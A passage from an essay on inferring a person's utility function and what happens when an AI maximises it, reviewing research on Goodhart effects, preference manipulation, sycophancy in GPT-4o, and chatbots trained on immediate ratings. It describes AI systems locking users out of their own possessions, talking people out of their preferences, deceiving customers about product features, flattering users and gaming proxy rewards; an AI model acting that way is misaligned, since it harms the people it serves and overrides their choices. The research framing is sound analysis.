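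- If they read the book about work first, they move to 0.75 and then back to 0.375, so they favour play.
- If they read the book about play first, they move to 0.25 and then up to 0.625, so they favour work.

Rereading the books doesn't help. Someone who keeps alternating between them ends up moving back and forth between one-third and two-thirds, and their preference depends on which book they finished last.

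The rule for how the books persuade is made up, and beliefs about facts needn't work this way. Someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion from two pieces of evidence, whichever comes first. But a book that changes what someone wants isn't evidence about anything independent of them, so no similar rule determines how much it should change their desires.

An AI that chose the reading order could determine the result. Arbital tries to rule out the worst cases by distinguishing valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. This distinction is supposed to rest on the person's own standards. Those standards easily exclude the pixels, but it is less clear whether they exclude a moving novel, or a month of simulated careers after which nothing else seems worth doing.

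Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, though he thought they might all lead to the same one. Where people's values depend on decisions they haven't yet made, he wanted the AI to keep their options open and wait.

### Small steps a long way from home

Designers could try to control the extrapolation by making each change small and asking each new version of the person to approve the next, but this can still produce a version the original person would have refused to become. Suppose the person plays games seven evenings a week and would like to play only two. Each time they give up an evening, they enjoy games a little less and admire hard work a little more, so they approve giving up another. After five steps they play twice a week, as they had hoped. After seven they don't play at all, and they start to wonder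 whether they need to see their friends on Sundays. Armstrong made the same point with an example he called "Mahatma Armstrong".

A commenter on Armstrong's essay about CEV suggested two tests for removing a desire such as an addict's craving for heroin. One is whether the person's earlier self would want the desire removed. The other is whether the person, with the desire gone and little else changed, would agree they were better off. The person who gives up games passes the second test at every step, because each version is glad of the change, but fails the first because their earlier self would object.

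The AI could give that earlier self a veto. The extrapolation would then stop at two evenings a week, but the veto would also block changes that the person can't yet appreciate. A man who grew up believing that women shouldn't vote might refuse to become someone who thinks they should. Yudkowsky's measure of distance is a compromise between having this veto and having none, since it lets a strange future self warn the person but not make their decisions.

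### Who approves the procedure

All these methods need someone to decide which information, arguments and changes count as improvements. Like Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner, an AI could have all the facts and still be unable to determine whether a calm mood is better than an excited one for judging a life.

The AI could use the procedure that the person favours now. But they may be as divided about procedures as they are about how to spend their evenings, and treating their present choice as final leaves no way to find out that it was a mistake. Asking what procedure they would favour once improved doesn't settle the choice either, because the answer depends on how the AI improves them. Their approval afterwards wouldn't show that the procedure was good, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

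Some critics of idealisation conclude that a person must eventually choose without deferring to a better version of themselves. On this view, what that version would want is advice the person can consider or ignore. If someone discovered that long reflection would make them cruel, they could reject that self and try to become someone else. An AI that maximised the cruel self's utility function would take that choice away.

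Defenders can accept much of this and still recommend modest improvements. People who are exhausted, frightened or badly informed can usually agree that they would judge better if they were rested, calmer and better informed, and they could then choose the next step better. This approach becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone and only hard questions about values remain.

The versions can also be useful without agreeing about everything. Someone's possible future selves might disagree about work and play, but hardly any will want to spend their life eating bricks. The AI could extrapolate the person with the games many times, varying the starting hour, the order of the books and the size of the steps. If nearly every version rejected the simulated career, the AI would have a good reason not to arrange one. If they were evenly split, it could leave the choice to the person,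 as with Yudkowsky's pizza toppings.

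## How an AI maximising the result would act differently from a person

Suppose the designers have settled on a utility function for the person with the games that ranks work above play. The person more or less agrees with that ranking, but follows it on some evenings, forgets it on others and drops it when a friend calls. An AI that maximised the function would follow it every time, with more foresight and more ways of getting results than the person has. It would do at least five things that the person doesn't, each because of a different fault in the function.

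### It never lets up

If the person works four evenings a week and plays on the other three, the softmax rule with α = 1 scores an evening of work about 0.29 points higher than an evening of play. An AI that always picks the option with the higher score would have them work all seven evenings.

This function wrongly scores each evening separately, so the seventh evening of work in a row counts as much as the first. Suppose instead that the first evening of work in a week is worth 7 points and each further one is worth a point less than the one before, while play starts at 5.5 and falls in the same way. The best week then has four evenings of work and three of play, which is what the person was already doing. Designers who score evenings separately will conclude that the person lapses three times a week, whereas those who allow for falling returns will find no lapses.

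The function may also leave out things the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a person who wants several things that compete for limited resources, and an AI maximising a proxy that rises with only some of them. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, everything missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If those levels are low enough and, roughly, no gain in one thing can make up for unlimited losses in another, there is no limit to how badly off the person can be. For example, an AI maximising a proxy that counted only marks and salary would leave the person with only as much sleep and company as those required.

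Tiredness and boredom partly protect people from this. Someone who resolves to work every evening usually gives up within weeks and notices what they were missing. An AI has no such limit unless its designers include one in the utility function. It can also keep pursuing a means instead of the goal, as Marklund and colleagues showed with an agent that stayed one step short of its goal.

Designers have a reason to favour long-term desires. The distant future matters to people only because they care how it goes, so their long-term desires seem the right guide to it. But an AI that takes its utility function from those desires will also apply that function to tonight, when there is much more reason to count the person's short-term desires.

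### It ties the person's hands

In the donut example, a planner who foresaw temptation took a longer route to avoid the shop. An AI that can predict the person's lapses has the same reason to prevent them, but it could go further by locking the console, selling it, or signing the person up for an evening course with a large cancellation fee.

Suppose the function scores an evening of work at 3 and an evening of play at 2, and the person plays on 40% of evenings if nobody stops them. An average evening is then worth 2.6. A lock that prevented play would raise this to 3, so over 30 evenings the AI would install one even if it caused the person up to 12 points of annoyance. Over ten years, the limit would rise to about 1,460 points.

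Now suppose that on one evening in ten an old friend is in town, and an evening of games with them is worth 8. The person knows this, but the function doesn't account for it. Without the lock, the average evening is worth 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.14, which is more than the 3 they get with it. The function counts every request to play as a lapse, even though the person makes some requests because of something they have learned.

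Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. They think it may be unclear which request the assistant should respect. People who bind themselves usually leave a way out. Ulysses' crew untied him once they had passed the island, and participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment could change their limits for the next day. An AI that maximised fulfilment of the woman's first request would have no reason to leave her one, because she might use it.

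### It goes where the function is least reliable

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an AI that optimises a proxy for the true objective usually does better on the true objective at first, but after some point further optimisation makes it do worse.

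*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The same numbers could apply to three kinds of evening, if the proxy is 60% the evening's true worth and 40% how satisfying it feels at the time.

| Evening | How often the person chooses it | True worth | How it feels | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
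| Play | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Simulated career | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On 98% of evenings, the proxy correctly ranks what the person did, with work above play. Without the AI, the person's evenings have an average true worth of 0.74. An AI that maximises the proxy puts the person in the simulated career every evening, which lowers the average to 0.4.

A proxy can have errors and still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy is within ε of the true worth for every available option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the best option's score is at most ε below its true worth, the AI's choice scores at least as high, and the true worth of that choice is at most ε below its score. The largest error in the table is 0.28, for work, so the AI's choice could be up to 0.56 worse than the best option,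 and it is 0.5 worse. The guarantee requires a limit on the error for every option, but designers can usually measure errors only on evenings like those the person has already had.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which a proxy can fail under optimisation, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished the year before. For the person with the games, they might look like this:

- Regressional: the evenings with the highest scores include many that the function happens to overrate. An AI that knows how noisy the function is can correct for this with Bayes' rule.
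- Extremal: students who spend six hours a day at a desk learn more than those who spend two, so the AI tries twenty.
- Causal: the desk is usually tidy on productive evenings, so the AI tidies the desk, and the person gets no more done.
- Adversarial: a games company finds out how the AI scores evenings and relabels its game as educational software.

Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply once the AI leaves the familiar range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives them as the main reason a language model's true scores can fall as its proxy scores rise. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps favouring length after it stops helping. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model using a reward based on surface features of its answers.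 The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the answers grew until they hit the length limit.

How much harm comes from maximising an inferred utility function depends on its errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers only options that score above a threshold on a proxy, then keeps raising the threshold. The true goal may rise towards its maximum or fall to its minimum, and there are cases in between. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) constructs a proxy whose top-ranked state is the one people value least.

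Rare, large errors matter most. If 10 of a million possible evenings are really worth 100 points and 1,000 ordinary ones score 100 by mistake, an AI that picks an evening with the top score will find a good one about 1% of the time. If the numbers were reversed, it would nearly always succeed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that without a mathematical description of the errors, nobody can tell harmless ones from those that lead to collapse under strong optimisation.

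Fitting the person's past choices is therefore too weak a standard for a function that a capable AI will maximise. A better standard is how much the person would value the world that the function ranks highest. By this standard, errors in translating the person's desires into goals for the AI also matter. A hungry person wants food in their own stomach. An AI has no stomach, so it has to convert this desire into a goal that the person has food. This conversion is fairly easy for food but harder for the desire to be someone who works, because the AI has to find what matches the person's idea of work in its own model of the world, and that idea may be muddled.

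One remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of an ordinary range of options instead of taking the best one. If the AI samples from the top 10% of the person's usual evenings by proxy score, it picks the simulated career a fifth of the time and work the rest, for an average true worth of 0.80, which is higher than either the person or the maximiser achieves. If it samples from the top 1%, it picks the simulated career every time, so the fraction has to be large compared with the share of options that the proxy badly overrates.

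*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy objective causes a catastrophe unless designers convey an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with a suitable proxy can still improve on how things are now if its capabilities are limited enough.

### It changes the person

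An AI can also raise its score by making the person easier to satisfy. Suppose the person rates an evening of work at 1 point while they still miss their games, and at 3 points once they no longer care about them. Talking them out of games takes one evening, which they rate at −5. Over five evenings, leaving them alone earns 5 points, while changing them earns −5 + 4 × 3 = 7. An AI that maximises the total over five or more evenings will therefore talk them out of games.

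Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that depends on the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they judge an outcome. The AI's actions can change that state. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at the time, the best plan over three or more steps is to convert him.

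A more general theorem covers settings with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the AI could achieve without it, the change is optimal when the planning horizon is long enough. A short horizon doesn't remove the problem, because some influence earns reward immediately and does harm later, as clickbait does.

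The designers could choose a different self to do the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each, which would affect the person with the games roughly as follows:

| Whose judgement counts | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| The person on each evening | Change them so that later evenings score higher |
| The person at the end | Change them more freely, since earlier objections don't count |
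| The person at the start | Hold them to wishes they have outgrown |
| The selves they would have become without the AI | Give up on improving their wishes beyond that |
| The person on each evening, with all influence forbidden | Do little or nothing |
| The person tonight, with no thought for tomorrow | Offer whatever pleases them tonight |
| One version that the designers pick | Serve that version, even if the person turns into someone else |
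| Every version they could become, compared with having no AI | Often nothing |

An AI that serves a person's original wishes may still have reason to act in ways that change them, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI that maximises his present wishes pushes him into poetry. He finds that he hates it, rating each step at −10, but the AI keeps him writing. The same could happen to the person who wants to be someone who works.

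Designers can't tell from the reward functions alone which influence is objectionable. Bob's numbers would also fit a pupil who hates the first piano lesson and loves every one after that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story can change our verdict even when the model stays the same.

### It trades in circles or rewrites its objective

If the designers don't resolve the person's inconsistencies and the AI adopts them, it might put off work every evening, like the person in Pitis's example. Others could also take advantage of the AI.

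Suppose an AI uses the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days, and is due 100 dollars in 30 days. A trader offers to replace that payment with 109 dollars in 31 days. The AI accepts because it values the new payment at 109/32 = 3.41 today and the old one at 100/31 = 3.23. On day 30, the trader offers to buy back the 109-dollar payment for 60 dollars in cash. That payment is still a day away, so the AI values it at 109/2 = 54.5 and accepts the 60 dollars. It now has 60 dollars on the day it would have received 100.

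*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a money pump that doesn't depend on time, in which an agent pays a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. A person would probably notice the loss after a round or two. Software that made a thousand of these trades a second would lose ten pounds a second until someone stopped it.

An AI that foresaw the trader's second offer would have a reason to rewrite its own objective. Keeping the 109 dollars is better by today's weights, so the AI could make those weights permanent. The weights it locked in would depend on when it rewrote itself. In Pitis's example, an AI that did so on the first evening would allow one evening of play, while one that waited until the tenth would allow ten.

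### Which differences the person would welcome

The most likely difference is fewer lapses. In Pitis's example, the person would rather always work than always play, whichever evening you ask them, so each evening they would rather have help with working than be left alone. Such help satisfies even the strictest objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, as long as the designers consult only the person's selves on those evenings. Talking the person out of games would not satisfy it, because the self who loves games would object.

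The strict objective counts every version of the person that could exist, including those the AI could create, and one of these might hate work. Designers would have to exclude versions that only manipulation could produce, and they would also have to judge what counts as manipulation.

The person's approval afterwards is weak evidence, since the AI may have produced it. A complaint is much stronger evidence, because an AI that maximises satisfaction would try to prevent one. It is better to describe the change and the method beforehand, and to ask for approval in the evening as well as the morning. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one self to another. The person could then accept losing interest in games through boredom but not through an AI's persuasion.

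Binding a person is easier to judge if the restriction expires by itself. If the lock on the console opens after two weeks, and the person lives without the lock for a while and then asks for it back, they probably want it. The twenty-hour study days and the trades that leave the person poorer wouldn't need this trial, because they serve neither the person's short-term nor their long-term desires.

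### Whether a capable AI must maximise one function

These predictions assume an AI that maximises something. Bales examines a popular argument that any sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. According to this argument, anyone who breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for doing so is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Developers will work hard to make AI competent, and competent systems don't accept such trades, so capable AI will meet the conditions.

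Bales rejects each step. No one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome however small the risk, which may be odd but isn't a guaranteed loss. An AI that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might deliberately pay the penny.

He also doubts that competence removes every weakness of this kind. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet boards survive in highly competitive markets. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, which work on perfectly consistent agents too. Making an AI consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on teaching it about the stock market, and exact maximisation takes more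 computation than any system has once the options are described in enough detail. An AI with circular preferences might not choose a consistent successor anyway. If it prefers C to A, it won't choose a successor that would pay to swap C for A.

We can't predict an AI's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises expected utility, because any behaviour fits some utility function. The agent with the fruit may prefer an apple first, a banana second, a carrot third and then an apple again. We also need to know which utility functions an AI is likely to have. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real risk.

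The evidence from language models is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices satisfy transitivity and continuity almost perfectly, and that fine-tuning can set a model's attitude to risk with high precision. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models also work towards the outcomes they choose. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted 94.4% of its remaining choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition.

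Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate test, both texts were written for the same promised outcome, but only one prompt urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred that text 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes did have some effect, since the models wrote worse texts when the money would go to something harmful. A consistent ranking can therefore describe a model's choices without determining how it acts, at least in short writing tasks.

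*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, a different mistake each time. An AI that single-mindedly pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias. In tasks from science questions to programming, variance made up a larger share of 2025 models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally inconsistent or somewhat more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that this makes research on misspecified goals more important relative to other alignment work, and an inferred utility function is one way to misspecify a goal.

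### Motives that need not be exactly right

Even if designers can build a maximiser, they may do better to build something else. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI a mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would have this result, but he denies that AI needs such goals to be useful.

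His alternative is an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, whatever the consequences for its other aims. Such motives apply more to actions than to outcomes. An AI that refuses to lie won't do so now even to avoid telling five lies later. It rules out dishonest options rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

Carlsmith thinks that filters tolerate errors better than goals do. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably although its concept of a cat differs from ours, but a search for the most catlike image possible might turn up something bizarre. Similarly, an AI might learn "schmonesty", which matches honesty during training but differs from it in some strange cases. This is dangerous only if the AI actually meets such cases and the difference leads it to seize power in them.

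This also weakens the demand for consistency over time. An AI that refuses to lie today and again tomorrow can rank its options coherently each day, even though no single fixed function describes it well. According to Carlsmith, the theorems about consistent choice don't rule this out. Any resulting losses may be small, and he says a person who wants to succeed often gains more from a public speaking class than from protection against circular trades.

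For the person with the games, the AI might help with work when asked and never lock them out of their own things. If its idea of "their own things" is slightly wrong, it may refuse to put away a borrowed controller, which is annoying but does little harm. If it instead maximised a utility function, a slight error in that function could leave the person with no evenings of play.

Carlsmith discusses a weakness of this approach at length. People will want AI to pursue some long-term results, such as finishing the degree, and the rules then get in the way. An AI that may not lock the console could hide the charger, or tell the person's friends that the person would rather not be invited. Adding rules blocks particular tricks but leaves the incentive in place. If the rules have too little weight, the AI overrides them when enough is at stake, and if they have too much, it becomes too cautious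 to be useful. A commenter on the essay doubts that current training would do more than add such rules as an outer layer to an AI that mainly aims at outcomes.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which has fewer ways to break the rules and which people can still check. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems much smarter than people, and would first use the intermediate systems to look for a better method.

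## What happened when systems were trained on short-term signals

Companies that rank posts or train chatbots rely heavily on what people click, how long they stay and how they rate an answer just after reading it, rather than on an idealised utility function. The results show what can go wrong at the first of the six steps, when most of the evidence comes from the moment of use. They can't establish that an AI with a carefully idealised function would fail in the same way.

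### A platform that can measure only time

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines why people might regret the hours they spend on an app, without assuming that the company is after profit. In its model, the company wants only to make its users happy, but it can't observe happiness, so it judges by how long they stay.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Suppose the person with the games opens an app that shows short gaming clips. Four numbers determine how the visit goes:

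- v is the average value of a clip to the forward-looking self while that self still wants to watch.
- W is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that the forward-looking self wants another. Once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that a clip hooks the impulsive self, which then starts the next clip without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

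The part of the visit that the forward-looking self wants lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip gains it v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) clips, and each one loses it W. Adding the two parts gives

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the person wants five clips on average, and the rest depends on p:

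| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted clips | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | The person stays away | 0 | 0 |

If a company makes its clips harder to stop watching, sessions get steadily longer until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only this property, p, changes, the longest possible session always leaves the user with zero welfare.

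Longer sessions can also mean higher welfare. If p is 0 and the company raises q to 0.875 by finding clips that hold the person's interest, sessions last eight clips and welfare is 8. In the table, welfare was 2 for a session of the same length. The company can't tell these cases apart by measuring sessions, however many it measures.

Removing every clip that makes people want another wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose those clips are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when sessions last between 13 and 14 clips.

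The model shows that good intentions and plenty of behavioural data aren't enough. It doesn't estimate how much of anyone's screen time is unwanted, which Allcott and colleagues tried to measure in their phone experiment. It also assumes from the start that a person's forward-looking preferences are the ones that count, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion does.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

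*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched its users' wishes. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting how a person would respond, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each participant, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

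The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers about the recent tweets varied.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
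| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones. The exception was politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that participants wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed, so the algorithm did much better when judged by time spent than by what people said they wanted.

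Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if the participant didn't and 0 if the participant was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than the algorithm's.

But nearly all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed people had asked for also showed them less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other. A modified version, which broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, greatly reduced the hostility without removing opponents' tweets in this way.

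Each participant rated both lists, which came from their own account at the same time, so the comparison is good evidence of what the algorithm added. The comparison covers one platform at one moment, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody used the third feed, which could draw on only about twenty tweets per person.

The answers also reflected a different short-term desire more than a long-term one. Participants said whether they wanted to see each tweet moments after reading it, and they might have answered differently after a year of such tweets. The lasting effects of a feed are uncertain too. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

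### Training a chatbot on first impressions

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a feed chooses from what other people have written. If the chatbot's developers reward it for pleasing people straight away, it can therefore learn to do so by giving them false beliefs.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of three products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

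A larger Llama model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, about 11,000 for each task. In the standard version, it judged each conversation before learning how the decision had turned out. During training, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three tasks. For one of the models, the average utility in the shopping task dropped below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, none of the three products had 8K resolution, but the trained chatbot said that two of them did.

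In the other version, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the simulated customer found out whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot. The chatbot therefore gained nothing by exaggerating to sell, for example, a television that lacked the 8K resolution the customer wanted. With this training, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

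| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The difference was so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But software supplied the judgements in training, and real people took part only in testing. The researchers also told participants what to look for and wrote the chatbots' replies into the scenarios beforehand, so the experiment was quite different from ordinary shopping.

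The customers wanted an 8K television before and after the purchase, and they gave the first chatbot a good rating only because they believed it. Showing people the outcome first works well against false beliefs like these, but it may help the person with the games much less, because their problem is temptation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users in ways the company hadn't intended. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version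 on Monday.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

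Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

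OpenAI wrote in a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and OpenAI had an interest in how the story sounded. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the new signal. The accounts are therefore better evidence that users' approval helped a bad update get released than that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery. They also suggest that the relevant "long term" can be quite short, since OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of wider use.

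### Approval and regret in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since compared approval with possible harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

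They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this harm had much lower approval than average. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases ended relationships or filed documents because of them, still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed no regret. Asking people later would therefore reveal the first kind of harm but could miss the second for as long as the false belief lasted.

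It isn't clear how much of this preference gets into a finished model. Sharma and colleagues used a model to help write 360 test prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind. They then used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This didn't noticeably change the share of harmful answers. The developers had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset the effect of users' approval without reversing it.

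These conversations came from real use, which the shopping experiment lacked, but they can't establish cause. Nobody rated a safer answer to the same question, people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and the software sometimes misclassified conversations. The researchers could also detect regret only if someone expressed it in the same conversation.

### Following people for weeks or months

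Random assignment can show whether the flattery itself makes a difference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. They instructed the AI to affirm the person's views, stay neutral or challenge them, depending on the group. A fourth group used no AI, bringing the total to 1,364 participants.

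Compared with the other two AI groups, people with the affirming AI felt better after their conversations, found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI than the neutral group was (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers think the AI made participants feel almost as understood as their friends and family did, which made those relationships seem less satisfying by comparison.

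In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Both immediate ratings and a seemingly informed choice would have favoured the AI with the worse effect on people's social satisfaction. That effect was only about a fifth of a point, though, and the flattery came from written instructions, so the experiment tests how flattery affects people, not whether training on their ratings produces it.

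Another measure of success, whether people act on advice, may not show whether the advice helped them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was neither better nor worse than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, though one conversation may be too little to change much. A company that counted all followed advice as beneficial would still have recorded many benefits that the well-being questionnaires didn't detect.

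The evidence on a full year of use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. The researchers adjusted for the high dropout rate, but users chose for themselves whether to have a companion, and people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep talking to one.

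Longer experiments would help but are hard to run. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial and acknowledges that this may have been too short to detect meaningful changes. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and its fixed tasks may have led people to use ChatGPT differently than usual.

### What the laboratories now measure

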